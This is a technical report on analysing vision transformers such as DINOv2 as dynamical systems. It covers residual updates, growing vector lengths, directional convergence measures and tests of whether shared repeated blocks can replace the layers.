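# Transformer depth as a dynamical system: how token representations move, settle and lose dimensions from layer to layer

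## Background: how a token's vector changes from layer to layer

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input, such as a sentence or an image, as a list of vectors called tokens, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to every vector. The vectors keep the same number of coordinates, so the successive versions of one token trace a path through a single space. Researchers can treat depth as time and study how fast the token moves, whether it comes to rest, and whether a disturbance would throw it off course. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) called this approach "dynamical interpretability" in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* and applied it to DINOv2, a widely used vision model.

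### The tokens of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which treats pieces of an image the way language models treat words. The network cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 256 patch tokens, each computed from 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours).

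The input sequence starts with a class token, followed by the image patches. The class token's starting vector is the same for every image. As the token passes through the layers, it takes in information from the patches, and its final vector is used as a summary of the whole image.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) later introduced register tokens to correct abnormally long token vectors in large vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2.4 per cent of patch tokens had output vectors longer than 150, while most stayed below 100. These outliers sat mostly on uniform background, and their lengths diverged from those of other patch tokens around layer 15 of 40. They had lost local information: a simple classifier could identify the position of 22.8 per cent of them, against 41.7 per cent of ordinary patch tokens. They had also gained information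 about the image as a whole. A classifier given a single outlier token identified the aircraft model in a photograph with 79.1 per cent accuracy, against 17.1 per cent when given a single ordinary patch token. Darcet and colleagues inferred that large networks reuse uninformative patches as scratch space, so they added registers for this purpose. These are extra tokens that have learned starting values, correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they settled on four.

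The role of registers is less clear than the reason they exist. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as dedicated units for internal computation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that a single constructed token can stand in for all four registers. The token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the registers' contribution, where 1 means the same direction. This suggests registers may mainly hold large activations. The difference matters when tracking a register through the layers, because a vector that stores one large constant would barely change direction, whatever the image showed.

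### One layer as one step in time

A layer consists of two steps. In the attention step, each token receives a weighted average of learned projections of all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match one another. In the feed-forward step, a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in. For token i at layer ℓ, and leaving out the normalisation that precedes each step:

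y_i = x_i(ℓ) + Attention_ℓ(x_1(ℓ), …, x_n(ℓ))_i

x_i(ℓ+1) = y_i + FeedForward_ℓ(y_i)

The running vector x_i is the token's residual stream. If x(ℓ) stands for all the tokens together and f_ℓ for everything that layer ℓ adds, the two lines become one:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

This has the form of a standard recipe for simulating motion. A differential equation dx/dt = g(x, t) gives the velocity of a point at each place and moment. Euler's method follows the point approximately by holding the velocity constant for a short time h and then computing it afresh:

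x(t+h) = x(t) + h · g(x(t), t)

Set h to 1, let the layer number play the part of t, and the residual update appears.

A transformer is a dynamical system in discrete time, since it has a state and a rule that produces the next state. Whether it approximates smooth motion has to be tested empirically. The additive form of the update does not show that it does, because any sequence of vectors can be written as "old value plus difference". The updates would also have to be small and change gradually from one layer to the next, and the architecture does not guarantee either.

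The state of the system is the full set of tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has one class token, four registers and 256 patches, each with 1,536 coordinates, the state contains about 400,000 numbers. The trajectory of one token is only part of the system's motion, and that token's next position depends on where all the others are.

### Length, direction and fixed points

A vector has a length and a direction. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by the length gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8), which is a point on the circle of radius 1. With more coordinates, the circle becomes a sphere. The cosine of two vectors is the dot product of their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

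An update can change a vector's length or its direction without changing the other. Adding (3, 4) to (3, 4) doubles the length and keeps the direction the same. Adding (1, −1) to (3, 4) gives (4, 3), which still has length 5 but is turned by about 16 degrees (a cosine of 0.96 with the old vector). Adding the same (1, −1) to the longer vector (30, 40) turns it by only 1.6 degrees.

Separating a vector's length from its direction suits transformers because of layer normalisation, which in a vision transformer precedes every attention and feed-forward step. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their spread, so doubling a vector barely changes the input to the next step. Length then matters mostly because it sets how far a given update can turn the vector.

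A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = 0. A vector's direction can also stay fixed while its length changes, as when (3, 4) becomes (6, 8) and then (12, 16). Nearby states may or may not move towards a fixed point. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the possibilities with three small two-dimensional networks, each with ten identical layers. Each layer multiplied the vector by a matrix, applied the tanh function to the result and added a tenth of that to the vector. The origin is a fixed point of all three networks. When the matrix's eigenvalues were both 2, vectors moved away from the origin, and two that began close together, at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), moved in opposite directions. When both were −2, every vector moved towards the origin and the differences between inputs faded. When they were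 i and −i, the vectors circled the origin and kept their distances from one another.

### One map repeated, or a different map each time

Haber and Ruthotto's ten layers were identical, which makes each of their examples an autonomous system, meaning the update depends only on the state. An ordinary transformer is non-autonomous because each layer has its own attention and feed-forward parameters, as *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out. Layers 5 and 30 would therefore update the same vector differently.

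Two toy systems show why this matters. System A applies the same map at every step, moving the point halfway towards (4, 0). System B applies a different map at each step, adding (2, 0), then (1, 0), then (0.5, 0), and so on, regardless of where the point is.

| Step | A from (0, 0) | B from (0, 0) | A from (0, 3) | B from (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1.5) | (2, 3) |
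| 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0.75) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | (3.5, 0) | (3.5, 0) | (3.5, 0.375) | (3.5, 3) |
| Limit | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |

From the origin, systems A and B follow the same path, slow down at the same rate and stop at the same point, (4, 0). From the second starting point, A also leads to (4, 0), but B follows a parallel path that stays 3 away from the first. If a continuous map is applied repeatedly and a trajectory settles, it must settle on a fixed point of that map. If the map changes from step to step, a trajectory can settle just because the updates shrink, without being attracted to any point. A token's vector could stop changing in the last layers for either reason, so settling alone doesn't show that it has reached an attractor in the strict sense.

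A trained transformer could still be close to the autonomous case if neighbouring layers had learned nearly the same function. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by replacing runs of layers with a single set of weights applied several times.

### Where the idea came from

The dynamical view began with residual networks, image classifiers from 2015 that already used the additive update. Two findings about them were hard to reconcile with the belief that each layer builds a new level of abstraction. Removing one layer from a residual network usually did little harm, whereas removing any one layer from VGG, an older network without the additive connections, raised its error on a ten-class task to around 90 per cent, which is chance. The error of a 110-layer residual network also rose only gradually as more of its layers were shuffled.

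Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a group of successive layers refines one estimate of the same features. If so, each unit's value should match its final value on average from the start of the group, and its scatter around that final value should shrink. They tested this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. The average error stayed near zero in the first three of the network's four groups, and the scatter fell from block to block. In the last group, the estimates were too low on average. These results support refinement within a group but do not show that the layers of a group compute the same function.

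Other researchers arrived at the same update from numerical analysis. The review *Ordinary Differential Equations For Deep Learning* (2019) lists half a dozen groups that had connected residual networks with the numerical solution of differential equations. Haber and Ruthotto wanted networks to be stable, so that a small disturbance of the input would not grow on its way through the layers. Their condition on the eigenvalues applies only if the weights change slowly enough with depth. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) took the limit as the number of layers grows and the steps shrink, and trained the resulting differential equation directly. On handwritten digits, their continuous network had an error rate of 0.42 per cent with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41 per cent and 0.60 million for a residual network. Digits are an easy task,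 but the result showed that continuous motion through depth could replace separately trained layers.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to transformers in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*. They treat each token as a particle. Attention corresponds to the interaction between particles, and the feed-forward step corresponds to the motion each particle would have on its own. A layer computes the two in turn, as some numerical solvers do. Lu and colleagues then redesigned the layer to follow a more accurate solver, with half a feed-forward step before attention and half after. The redesigned network beat the standard one on their language tasks.

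All of this work used the analogy mainly to design networks or to explain why they train well. A few papers analyzed trajectories in language models in 2023 and 2024, and using the analogy for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, became more common in 2025. Jacobs and colleagues applied it to vision models that December. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) starts from the same residual update and studies how each layer of three large language models stretches, shrinks or rotates small changes in its input.

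### DINOv2 and how its quality is measured

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained *DINOv2*, a family of vision transformers, on 142 million unlabelled images. Two copies of a network, a student and a slowly updated teacher, process different crops of the same image, and training pushes the student's class token towards the teacher's output. A second objective trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Training therefore shapes the final class and patch tokens directly, but it affects the register tokens, which later versions of the model added, only through their influence on the other tokens.

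To measure what such a network has learned, researchers freeze it and train a single linear layer, called a linear probe, on its output. A good score means that the output contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Two common benchmarks are ImageNet-1k and ADE20k. In ImageNet-1k, the task is to classify each image into one of 1,000 categories, and the score is the percentage of correct first guesses. In ADE20k, the task is segmentation, which means labeling every pixel. Its score, mean intersection over union, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a category divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories. Classification depends heavily on the class token and segmentation on the patch tokens, so a change that damages one kind of token can lower one score but not the other.

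The largest model, DINOv2-Giant, has 40 layers, vectors of width 1,536 and 1.1 billion parameters. Oquab and colleagues report that it scores 86.5 per cent on ImageNet and 49.0 on ADE20k. DINOv2-Base, which they trained to match Giant's outputs, has 12 layers and vectors of width 768, and scores 84.5 per cent and 47.3 on the same benchmarks.

Jacobs and colleagues measured the dynamics on DINOv2 Giant with four registers, taking most averages over 10,000 ImageNet validation images cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Their weight-sharing experiments on DINOv2 used Base, also with four registers, as their released code confirms. So their evidence that a few repeated blocks can replace Base's 12 layers is not yet evidence that Giant's 40 layers, whose trajectories they describe, behave like a repeated map.

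## Convergence in direction while vectors grow longer

A token's vector converges only if its length and direction both settle. Jacobs and colleagues found that in DINOv2 Giant the lengths of class, register and patch token vectors increase steadily with depth, and concluded that the vectors themselves cannot converge. Lengths can grow and still converge, as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on approaches 2, but not if they increase steadily without levelling off. Jacobs and colleagues therefore divided each vector by its length and studied whether the directions converge.

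### Why the vectors lengthen

Much of the growth comes from the additive update itself. If a layer adds the update u to the vector x, the new squared length is

|x + u|² = |x|² + |u|² + 2 x·u

The vector gets longer unless u points against x strongly enough for the last term to outweigh |u|². *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls this a geometric bias towards growth. Layer normalisation also removes the length from a layer's input, so the layer cannot scale its update to the length of the vector it will be added to.

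*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers independent random updates of length 1. After L layers the expected squared length is L, so the vector is about √L long. In 1,536 dimensions, as in DINOv2 Giant, two random vectors are almost perpendicular (their cosine is typically about 0.03 in absolute value), so each new update turns the growing vector less than the one before. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) also notes that updates become smaller relative to the accumulated vector. This effect, dilution, slows the vector's turning without pulling it towards any particular direction.

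Trained networks can offset dilution by making later updates larger. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that all attention and feed-forward steps start training with outputs of the same expected length. Training could enlarge the later outputs, although weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this. The learned gain by which layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate can also make later updates larger. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that these gains grow with depth in 16 language models from nine families, most clearly before the feed-forward step.

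The remaining dilution therefore differs between networks and between layers. In the large language model Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured each update's length as a fraction of the running vector's length. The fraction stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

The growth can be very large in vision models. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, averaged the lengths of patch tokens over 50,000 ImageNet images. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average length was 63 times greater after the last layer than after the first, and it grew most steeply in the later layers. Two DINOv2-type models trained on microscope images of tissue did not show this late surge, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

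Srivastava and Kanan don't consider the growth a defect, although most researchers have treated it as one and designed networks to suppress it. Their modified network lets the vectors grow more than usual while controlling what each layer reads and adds. It reached the loss of a standard 1.3-billion-parameter language model with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute. A network can therefore train well while its vectors grow, and dividing out their length is a choice about what to measure.

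### The cosine with the last layer

To measure convergence, Jacobs and colleagues compared a token's direction at each layer with its direction at the last layer. If x̂(ℓ) = x(ℓ)/|x(ℓ)| is the direction at layer ℓ and L is the last layer, their measure is

γ_ℓ = x̂(ℓ) · x̂(L)

This cosine is 1 when the token already points the way it will point at the end.

Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the average curves for DINOv2 Giant were S-shaped for all three kinds of token, rising slowly, then faster, then flattening near 1. Registers approached their final directions earliest. Patch tokens followed with a smoother rise, and the class token reached its final direction only in the last phase, the final run of similar layers.

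Jacobs and colleagues interpreted the flattening as a sign of a directional fixed point, and the acceleration of γ late in the network as a sign that attraction strengthens in the last phase.

### What γ would show if nothing settled

At the last layer, γ compares a token's direction with itself, so it equals 1 in every network, including one whose tokens turn at random. In such a network γ would also tend to rise over the last few layers, so a late rise does not by itself show that directions are converging.

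A little algebra separates the part of γ that comes from lengths. Let w be the sum of all updates after layer ℓ, so that x(L) = x(ℓ) + w. Then

γ_ℓ = (|x(ℓ)| / |x(L)|) · (1 + a_ℓ), where a_ℓ = x(ℓ)·w / |x(ℓ)|²

The first factor is the length ratio, the vector's length at layer ℓ divided by its final length. The number a_ℓ is positive if the later layers, taken together, add to the direction already present, and negative if they cancel part of it. If all later updates are perpendicular to x(ℓ), then a_ℓ is 0 and γ_ℓ equals the length ratio, so it contains no information beyond the lengths.

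Two calculations made for this report illustrate this, using invented updates rather than a network's activations. In the first, a vector starts at zero and receives 40 updates of equal length, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Its length after ℓ layers is proportional to √ℓ, so γ_ℓ = √(ℓ/40). The second spreads DINOv3's 63-fold growth evenly over the 11 steps between the first and last of 12 layers, so the vector lengthens by a factor of 63^(1/11), or about 1.46, at each step. If each update is again perpendicular to everything before it, it turns the vector by arccos(1/1.46), or about 47 degrees.

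| Equal steps: layer (of 40) | γ | Turn at next layer | Even growth: layer (of 12) | γ | Turn at next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 18° | 6 | 0.10 | 47° |
| 20 | 0.71 | 13° | 9 | 0.32 | 47° |
| 36 | 0.95 | 9° | 11 | 0.69 | 47° |
| 40 | 1 | – | 12 | 1 | – |

With steps of equal length, the direction turns more and more slowly but never converges. It turns by 45 degrees between layers 10 and 20, by another 45 between layers 20 and 40, and would turn by 45 more by layer 80, even though it appears almost settled by layer 36.

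With even growth, the direction keeps turning without slowing down, yet γ still climbs to 1, fastest at the end. The late acceleration that Jacobs and colleagues associate with attraction therefore also appears where there is no attraction. A vector of constant length that turned by 47 degrees at every layer, each time in a new random direction, would have the same γ curve on average, so the curve does not depend on the vector getting longer.

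Neither calculation gives an S-shaped curve, however. The equal-step curve rises fastest at the start and bends downwards, while the even-growth curve bends upwards throughout. A curve that ends flat and close to 1 requires small turns in the last layers. If γ is 0.99 at two successive layers, both directions lie within 8.1 degrees of the final one, so the turn between them is at most 16.2 degrees.

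The flat top of the DINOv2 curves is a property of that model, not a consequence of how γ is defined. One layer before the end, γ is the cosine of the angle by which the last layer turns a token. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that the last layer of Pythia, a family of language models, turns most tokens by nearly 90 degrees, so in Pythia γ would be close to 0 at that point.

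Perpendicular updates could still produce an S-shape if they were small in the early layers, large in the middle and small again at the end. But the length would then also follow an S-shape and level off in the last layers, whereas Jacobs and colleagues report steady growth. Wherever γ is already close to 1 and the vector still grows a lot afterwards, a_ℓ must be positive, which means that the later layers add to the existing direction. This is the best argument in their data that dilution is not the only cause, but it is qualitative because they present γ and the lengths as separate curves and do not compare them layer by layer.

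A few large coordinates could also keep γ high. If one coordinate keeps the same sign and holds 95 per cent of a vector's squared length at every layer, the cosine between the vector's directions at any two layers is at least 0.90, whatever the values of the other coordinates. Such concentration does occur in transformers. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found activations more than 3,000 times the mean. Registers may be especially prone to it if their main function is to hold large values. Subtracting the average vector over many images at each layer and recomputing γ would show whether the part that varies from image to image also settles.

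Each layer applies its own normalisation gains, so the layers would receive different inputs even if a representation's direction stayed constant. In Llama 2 7B the gains change in pattern as well as in size. When Srivastava and Kanan plotted the gain vectors in two dimensions, successive layers traced an arc of about 143 degrees. About 1 per cent of the coordinates accounted for this rotation, while the rest mostly grew together. A constant direction is therefore a weaker condition than a fixed point of one repeated map.

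### Large late updates and settled directions

Dilution would require the late updates to be small compared with the accumulated vector. Tomar and colleagues found that the late updates to the patch tokens were larger than that vector in the self-supervised models they studied, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images without labels.

An update as long as the vector it joins turns that vector by 45 degrees if the two are perpendicular. To turn it by 5 degrees or less, the update must point within 10 degrees of it. With updates this large, directions could therefore settle only by reinforcement, without dilution, as the late layers kept adding vectors in almost the same direction. The vector would nearly double in length at each of these layers. If the last layer turned it by 5 degrees, γ one layer before the end would be 0.996, although the length ratio would be only 0.50.

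Tomar and colleagues call their measure the residual-to-output ratio and explain it as a comparison with the accumulated representation, which could mean the vector before or after the addition. If it means the vector after the addition, an update that points along the old vector cannot produce a ratio above 1, because it is always shorter than the sum of the two. The old vector, the update and the new vector form a triangle, in which the angle opposite the update is the change in direction. If the update is longer than the new vector, and the new vector is longer than the old one, the update is the longest side, so this angle is at least 60 degrees. On this reading, the patch tokens change direction sharply in the late layers and have not settled.

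Their measurements do not directly contradict the γ curves, because the DINOv2 and DINOv3 models in their natural-image experiments have 12 layers, whereas Jacobs and colleagues studied the 40-layer Giant. The ratio can also average above 1 without exceeding 1 for every token. But the flattening of γ in Giant does not give us reason to expect the same in the smaller models, and the 12-layer DINOv2 is the model whose layers Jacobs and colleagues replaced with repeated blocks.

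The tissue models offer a cleaner test because their vectors don't lengthen sharply in the late layers. A flat top in their γ curves would therefore be harder to attribute to growing vector length.

### Whether updates reinforce the existing direction

Updates in trained networks are often far from perpendicular to the running vector, and the sign of the alignment varies. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's update and the running vector in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The cosine was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, meaning that those layers partly cancelled the running vector. Around the middle it switched abruptly to positive, meaning that the updates reinforced the vector, so γ would probably lie above the length ratio in the second half of this network. The updates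 also become small relative to the running vector at about the same depth.

In *Revisiting Residual Connections*, however, Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that the same cosine fell as they trained a six-layer vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes. It often became negative, so the updates partly opposed the running vector. They then trained networks that add only the part of each update perpendicular to the running vector. With 12 layers, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.1 to 75.5 per cent. A transformer can therefore work well even if its updates never directly reinforce the vector's current direction. In such a network, the direction can change more slowly from layer to layer only if the vectors grow or the updates shrink. Oh and colleagues trained these models from scratch with supervision, so their results do not establish the sign of the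 alignment in DINOv2.

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, apply the same split to pretrained language models. They write an update as αx + u⊥, where u⊥ is perpendicular to x. The new vector is then (1 + α)x + u⊥. As long as 1 + α is positive, the angle θ by which it turns satisfies

tan θ = |u⊥| / ((1 + α)|x|)

A positive α reduces the turn, a negative one increases it, and a longer x reduces it whatever the layer's update. In two Qwen3 models, He and colleagues found substantial components parallel to x at every depth they sampled. But their ratio uses the absolute value of α, so it does not show whether these components reinforce x or partly cancel it.

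Their interventions support the focus on directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, they rescaled either the parallel or the perpendicular part of the updates in all layers and left the other part unchanged. Even small changes to the perpendicular part sharply worsened the model's text predictions. Rescaling the parallel part of the attention updates did much less harm, but performance collapsed when the parallel part of the feed-forward updates was enlarged or reversed. The parallel part therefore still matters, because it changes the vector's length and so affects how far later updates can turn it.

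Liu and colleagues found that in Pythia's middle layers, most tokens turn by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer while their lengths change little, so neither settling nor dilution dominates. An update that turns a vector by 26 degrees without changing its length must point slightly against it, with a cosine of about −0.22. The turns per layer are smaller in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, so small turns can just mean that a network spreads its movement over more layers.

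### Telling settling from dilution

Angular speed avoids the built-in end point of γ. It is the angle between directions at successive layers:

s_ℓ = arccos(x̂(ℓ+1) · x̂(ℓ))

If a direction is settling, this angle should fall towards zero. The even-growth calculation fails this test because its angle stays at 47 degrees. Jacobs and colleagues report that the class token of DINOv2 turns faster near the end, so it fails too, even though its γ necessarily rises to 1 there.

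But falling angular speed does not rule out dilution. In the equal-step calculation the angle falls from 45 degrees after the first layer to 9 degrees at the end, although every update is as large and as new as the first. Comparing γ with the length ratio exposes this case. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

a_ℓ = γ_ℓ · |x(L)| / |x(ℓ)| − 1

With equal perpendicular steps, a_ℓ is zero at every layer. If γ is instead 0.98 at a layer where the vector has reached 70 per cent of its final length, a_ℓ is 0.40. The later layers then add 40 per cent of the vector's current length along its current direction, which dilution by perpendicular updates cannot produce.

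The comparison works only for vectors that grow. If the length stays constant, the length ratio is 1 and γ cannot exceed it, however well the direction has settled, so angular speed is the better guide. The size of the perpendicular part, |u⊥|, helps in both cases. Under pure dilution, |u⊥| stays the same while the angle shrinks, but when the length is constant, |u⊥| must shrink for the direction to settle.

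Changing the reference layer is another check on γ. In the equal-step calculation, a γ curve with layer 30 as its reference instead of layer 40 has the same shape and reaches 0.95 at layer 27. If the DINOv2 curves also flattened just before an arbitrary earlier reference layer, the flattening would not be specific to the last layers.

A token's direction can pass all of these tests even if the layers' updates depend little on the token's state. If every layer added the same fixed vector to every token, each token would gradually line up with that vector, so the turns would shrink and γ would lie above the length ratio. Measurements along one undisturbed path would then look like settling, even though the updates did not depend on the image.

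## Whether successive layers repeat the same computation

An attractor in the strict sense requires the same map to be applied repeatedly, but a transformer's layers have different weights. The idea can still apply approximately if several consecutive layers compute nearly the same function. Each run of such layers would have its own attractors, and a token's representation would move towards one of them until the next run began.

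### The block-recurrent hypothesis

Jacobs and colleagues turned this possibility into a claim that they could test. Under their block-recurrent hypothesis, the layers of a trained vision transformer form a few consecutive phases, and within each phase one shared block, applied once per layer, can replace the separately trained layers. Let x(0) be the token vectors that enter the first layer and x(ℓ) those that leave layer ℓ. The hypothesis holds with tolerance ε if there are shared blocks B_1, …, B_k, with k much smaller than ℓ, such that

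E ‖ x(ℓ) − B_k^(n_k)( … B_2^(n_2)( B_1^(n_1)( x(0) ) ) … ) ‖ ≤ ε, where n_1 + n_2 + … + n_k = ℓ

B_1^(n_1) means n_1 applications of B_1 in a row. The double bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences between all coordinates of the two sets of vectors, and E denotes the average of this quantity over natural images. In a 12-layer network with two blocks, applied seven and five times, the state after layer 9 should be close to the result of applying B_1 seven times and then B_2 twice.

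The condition covers every layer because, if it covered only the last, one block could perform the whole computation while the others passed its result along. The shared version must also use as much computation as the original. But the definition sets no value for ε. Any network satisfies it if ε is large enough, and no real network is likely to satisfy it with ε = 0, so block recurrence is a matter of degree. The evidence therefore depends on comparing how closely shared blocks match the original network, how closely other replacements match it, and how well shared blocks imitate networks in which nothing repeats.

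### Finding the phases

Jacobs and colleagues compared the token vectors at every pair of layers to find where phases begin and end. They built a matrix whose entry S_ij is the cosine similarity between a token's vectors after layers i and j, averaged over tokens and images. In all the vision transformers they examined, the matrix had squares of high similarity along its diagonal, so the layers formed groups of consecutive layers with similar token vectors.

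They then searched for the best division into k segments. A segment from layer i to layer j, containing n layers, scores

g(i, j) = (sum of S_pq over all p and q from i to j) / n²

This is the average similarity within the segment, including each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. The best division has the highest total score. A dynamic programme, a method that builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems, finds it without trying every division. If D(t, j) is the best score for dividing the first j layers into t segments, then

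D(1, j) = g(1, j)

D(t, j) = the largest value of D(t−1, i) + g(i+1, j) over all i < j

where i is the last layer before the new segment.

Suppose a model has four layers, with a similarity of 0.9 between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 3 and 4, and 0.3 between all other pairs. Grouping the layers into these two pairs gives each segment a score of (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.95, for a total of 1.90. If layer 1 forms its own segment, it scores 1, but the other three layers score only (3 + 2 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9))/9 = 0.67, for a total of 1.67. Splitting off layer 4 also gives 1.67, so the programme returns the two pairs.

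The procedure returns k segments whether or not the network has phases. Suppose instead that similarity fades evenly, from 0.9 between neighbours to 0.8 two layers apart and 0.7 three layers apart. Splitting the layers into pairs again scores 1.90, and splitting off an end layer scores slightly more, 1.91. So a high score is not evidence of a phase. Comparing similarity within segments with similarity across their boundaries is more informative. Jacobs and colleagues also allow a minimum segment length, which can stop the procedure from splitting off single layers.

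The best division of DINOv2-Base into two segments was layers 1–7 and 8–12. With three segments, layers 8–12 split into 8–10 and 11–12, and with four, layers 1–7 also split into 1–4 and 5–7. The programme could have moved the boundary after layer 7 each time but kept it, which is some evidence that the boundary is real.

To check whether the boundaries matter, Jacobs and colleagues trained shared blocks to imitate a vision transformer that classified CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, with 90.7 per cent accuracy. They compared three kinds of division: their own, ten random divisions into consecutive segments, and ten random groupings of non-consecutive layers. Their own divisions often beat the random ones by more than one standard deviation. This margin is modest, because about one in six random results would lie that far above their average if they followed a normal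 distribution.

### Training shared blocks to follow the layers

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that two layers can produce similar vectors through different computations, so the matrix alone could not show whether layers repeat the same computation. They therefore built Raptor, a network in which each shared block has the architecture of one DINOv2 layer and replaces all the layers of a phase. Training adjusts the blocks so that their outputs match DINOv2's vectors after every layer.

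Teacher forcing trains such a block by giving it DINOv2's true state at one layer and having it produce the state at the next. Autoregressive training instead gives the block its own output from the previous step, so errors can build up and training can correct for them. Jacobs and colleagues first trained each block separately on an equal mixture of the two methods, and phased out teacher forcing over the first five of 20 passes through the ImageNet training images. They then joined the blocks and trained them together for another 20 passes, using only Raptor's own states.

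With two, three and four shared blocks, Raptor reached 81.2, 83.0 and 83.2 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 84.5 per cent for DINOv2-Base. It lost more on segmentation. On ImageNet, two blocks kept 96 per cent of DINOv2-Base's accuracy and three kept 98 per cent, though the abstract of the conference version of *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues) gives 94 per cent for two blocks. DINOv2-Small, which has 12 separate but narrower layers, scores 80.9 per cent, slightly less than Raptor with two blocks.

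The training method made a large difference. Adding its parts one at a time changed the accuracy of the three-block model as follows:

| Training of the three-block model | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 3.9 |
| Add autoregressive training | 72.7 |
| Add the layer number as an input | 75.2 |
| Give the class token more weight | 76.7 |
| Train all blocks together | 82.4 |
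| Fine-tune the classifier | 83.0 |

The 3.9 per cent is relevant to attractors because it shows that learning to imitate the steps along a path does not guarantee stability around that path. A block trained only on DINOv2's true states learns to imitate single steps, but its small errors lead to states absent from its training data, where it no longer imitates DINOv2 well. If the learned map had strongly attracted nearby states towards DINOv2's path, it would have damped these errors.

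Even the fully trained versions of Raptor follow DINOv2 only loosely. The cosine similarity between their vectors and DINOv2's stays mostly above 0.7 through the layers, but 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Agreement is high at the last layer, which is the only one the classifier uses, so classification accuracy overstates how closely Raptor follows DINOv2 across all the layers.

Jacobs and colleagues also connect the hypothesis with Levin complexity, which measures a computation by the length of a program for it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. They prove that when ε = 0, a network's Levin complexity is at most the sum of the description length of its k blocks, a term of order k log ℓ for the repetition counts, the logarithm of the original running time, and a constant. Sharing blocks shortens the program without slowing it down. The proof requires exact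 equality, and every Raptor has some error, so the short description applies to Raptor and only approximately to DINOv2.

### The layer number as an extra input

Raptor's blocks receive more than the state. A small network takes the number of the layer to be imitated and turns it into three lists of factors, with one factor per coordinate. Leaving out normalisation and a fixed rescaling, a step becomes

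y = x + s_att · Attention(x)

z = y + s_ff · FeedForward(y)

new x = s_out · z

The attention and feed-forward weights stay the same throughout a phase, but the factors change from layer to layer, so the map changes too. Jacobs and colleagues therefore describe Raptor as non-autonomous. In their hypothesis, B_1^(n_1) stands for repetitions of one block without a layer number, so the models that produced the accuracy figures do not strictly fit the formula.

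The layer number added 2.5 points, but Jacobs and colleagues introduced it before training all the blocks together, so its contribution to the final 83.0 per cent is unknown. Joint training might have made up for its absence, and a model without the layer number would be better evidence that the layers repeat the same computation.

With this input, a shared block can reproduce a network that has no attractors. For example, a block that always adds (2, 0), scaled by factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, exactly reproduces system B of the earlier toy example, whose steps shrink regardless of where the point is. Points that start apart stay apart, even though every layer uses the same weights.

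### Swapped, skipped and untrained layers

Jacobs and colleagues also tested the original layers of DINOv2-Base, without training any replacements, by overwriting one, two or three layers with copies of others. Accuracy held up when the copies came from the same phase as the layers they replaced and collapsed when they came from a different one. This test compares the layers' functions more directly than the cosine matrix does, because a copied layer has to work on states that another layer normally receives.

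However, layers in the same phase are also closer together. In the three-phase division, they are 2.4 layers apart on average, compared with 5.5 for layers in different phases. Neighbouring layers might be interchangeable whether or not a phase boundary separates them. Comparing an exchange of layers 7 and 8, which are neighbours in different phases, with an exchange of layers 1 and 7, which are far apart in the same phase, would separate the effect of phase from that of distance. Removing layers instead of replacing them would show whether the copied layer performs the missing computation or the network would work without it, as residual networks often do.

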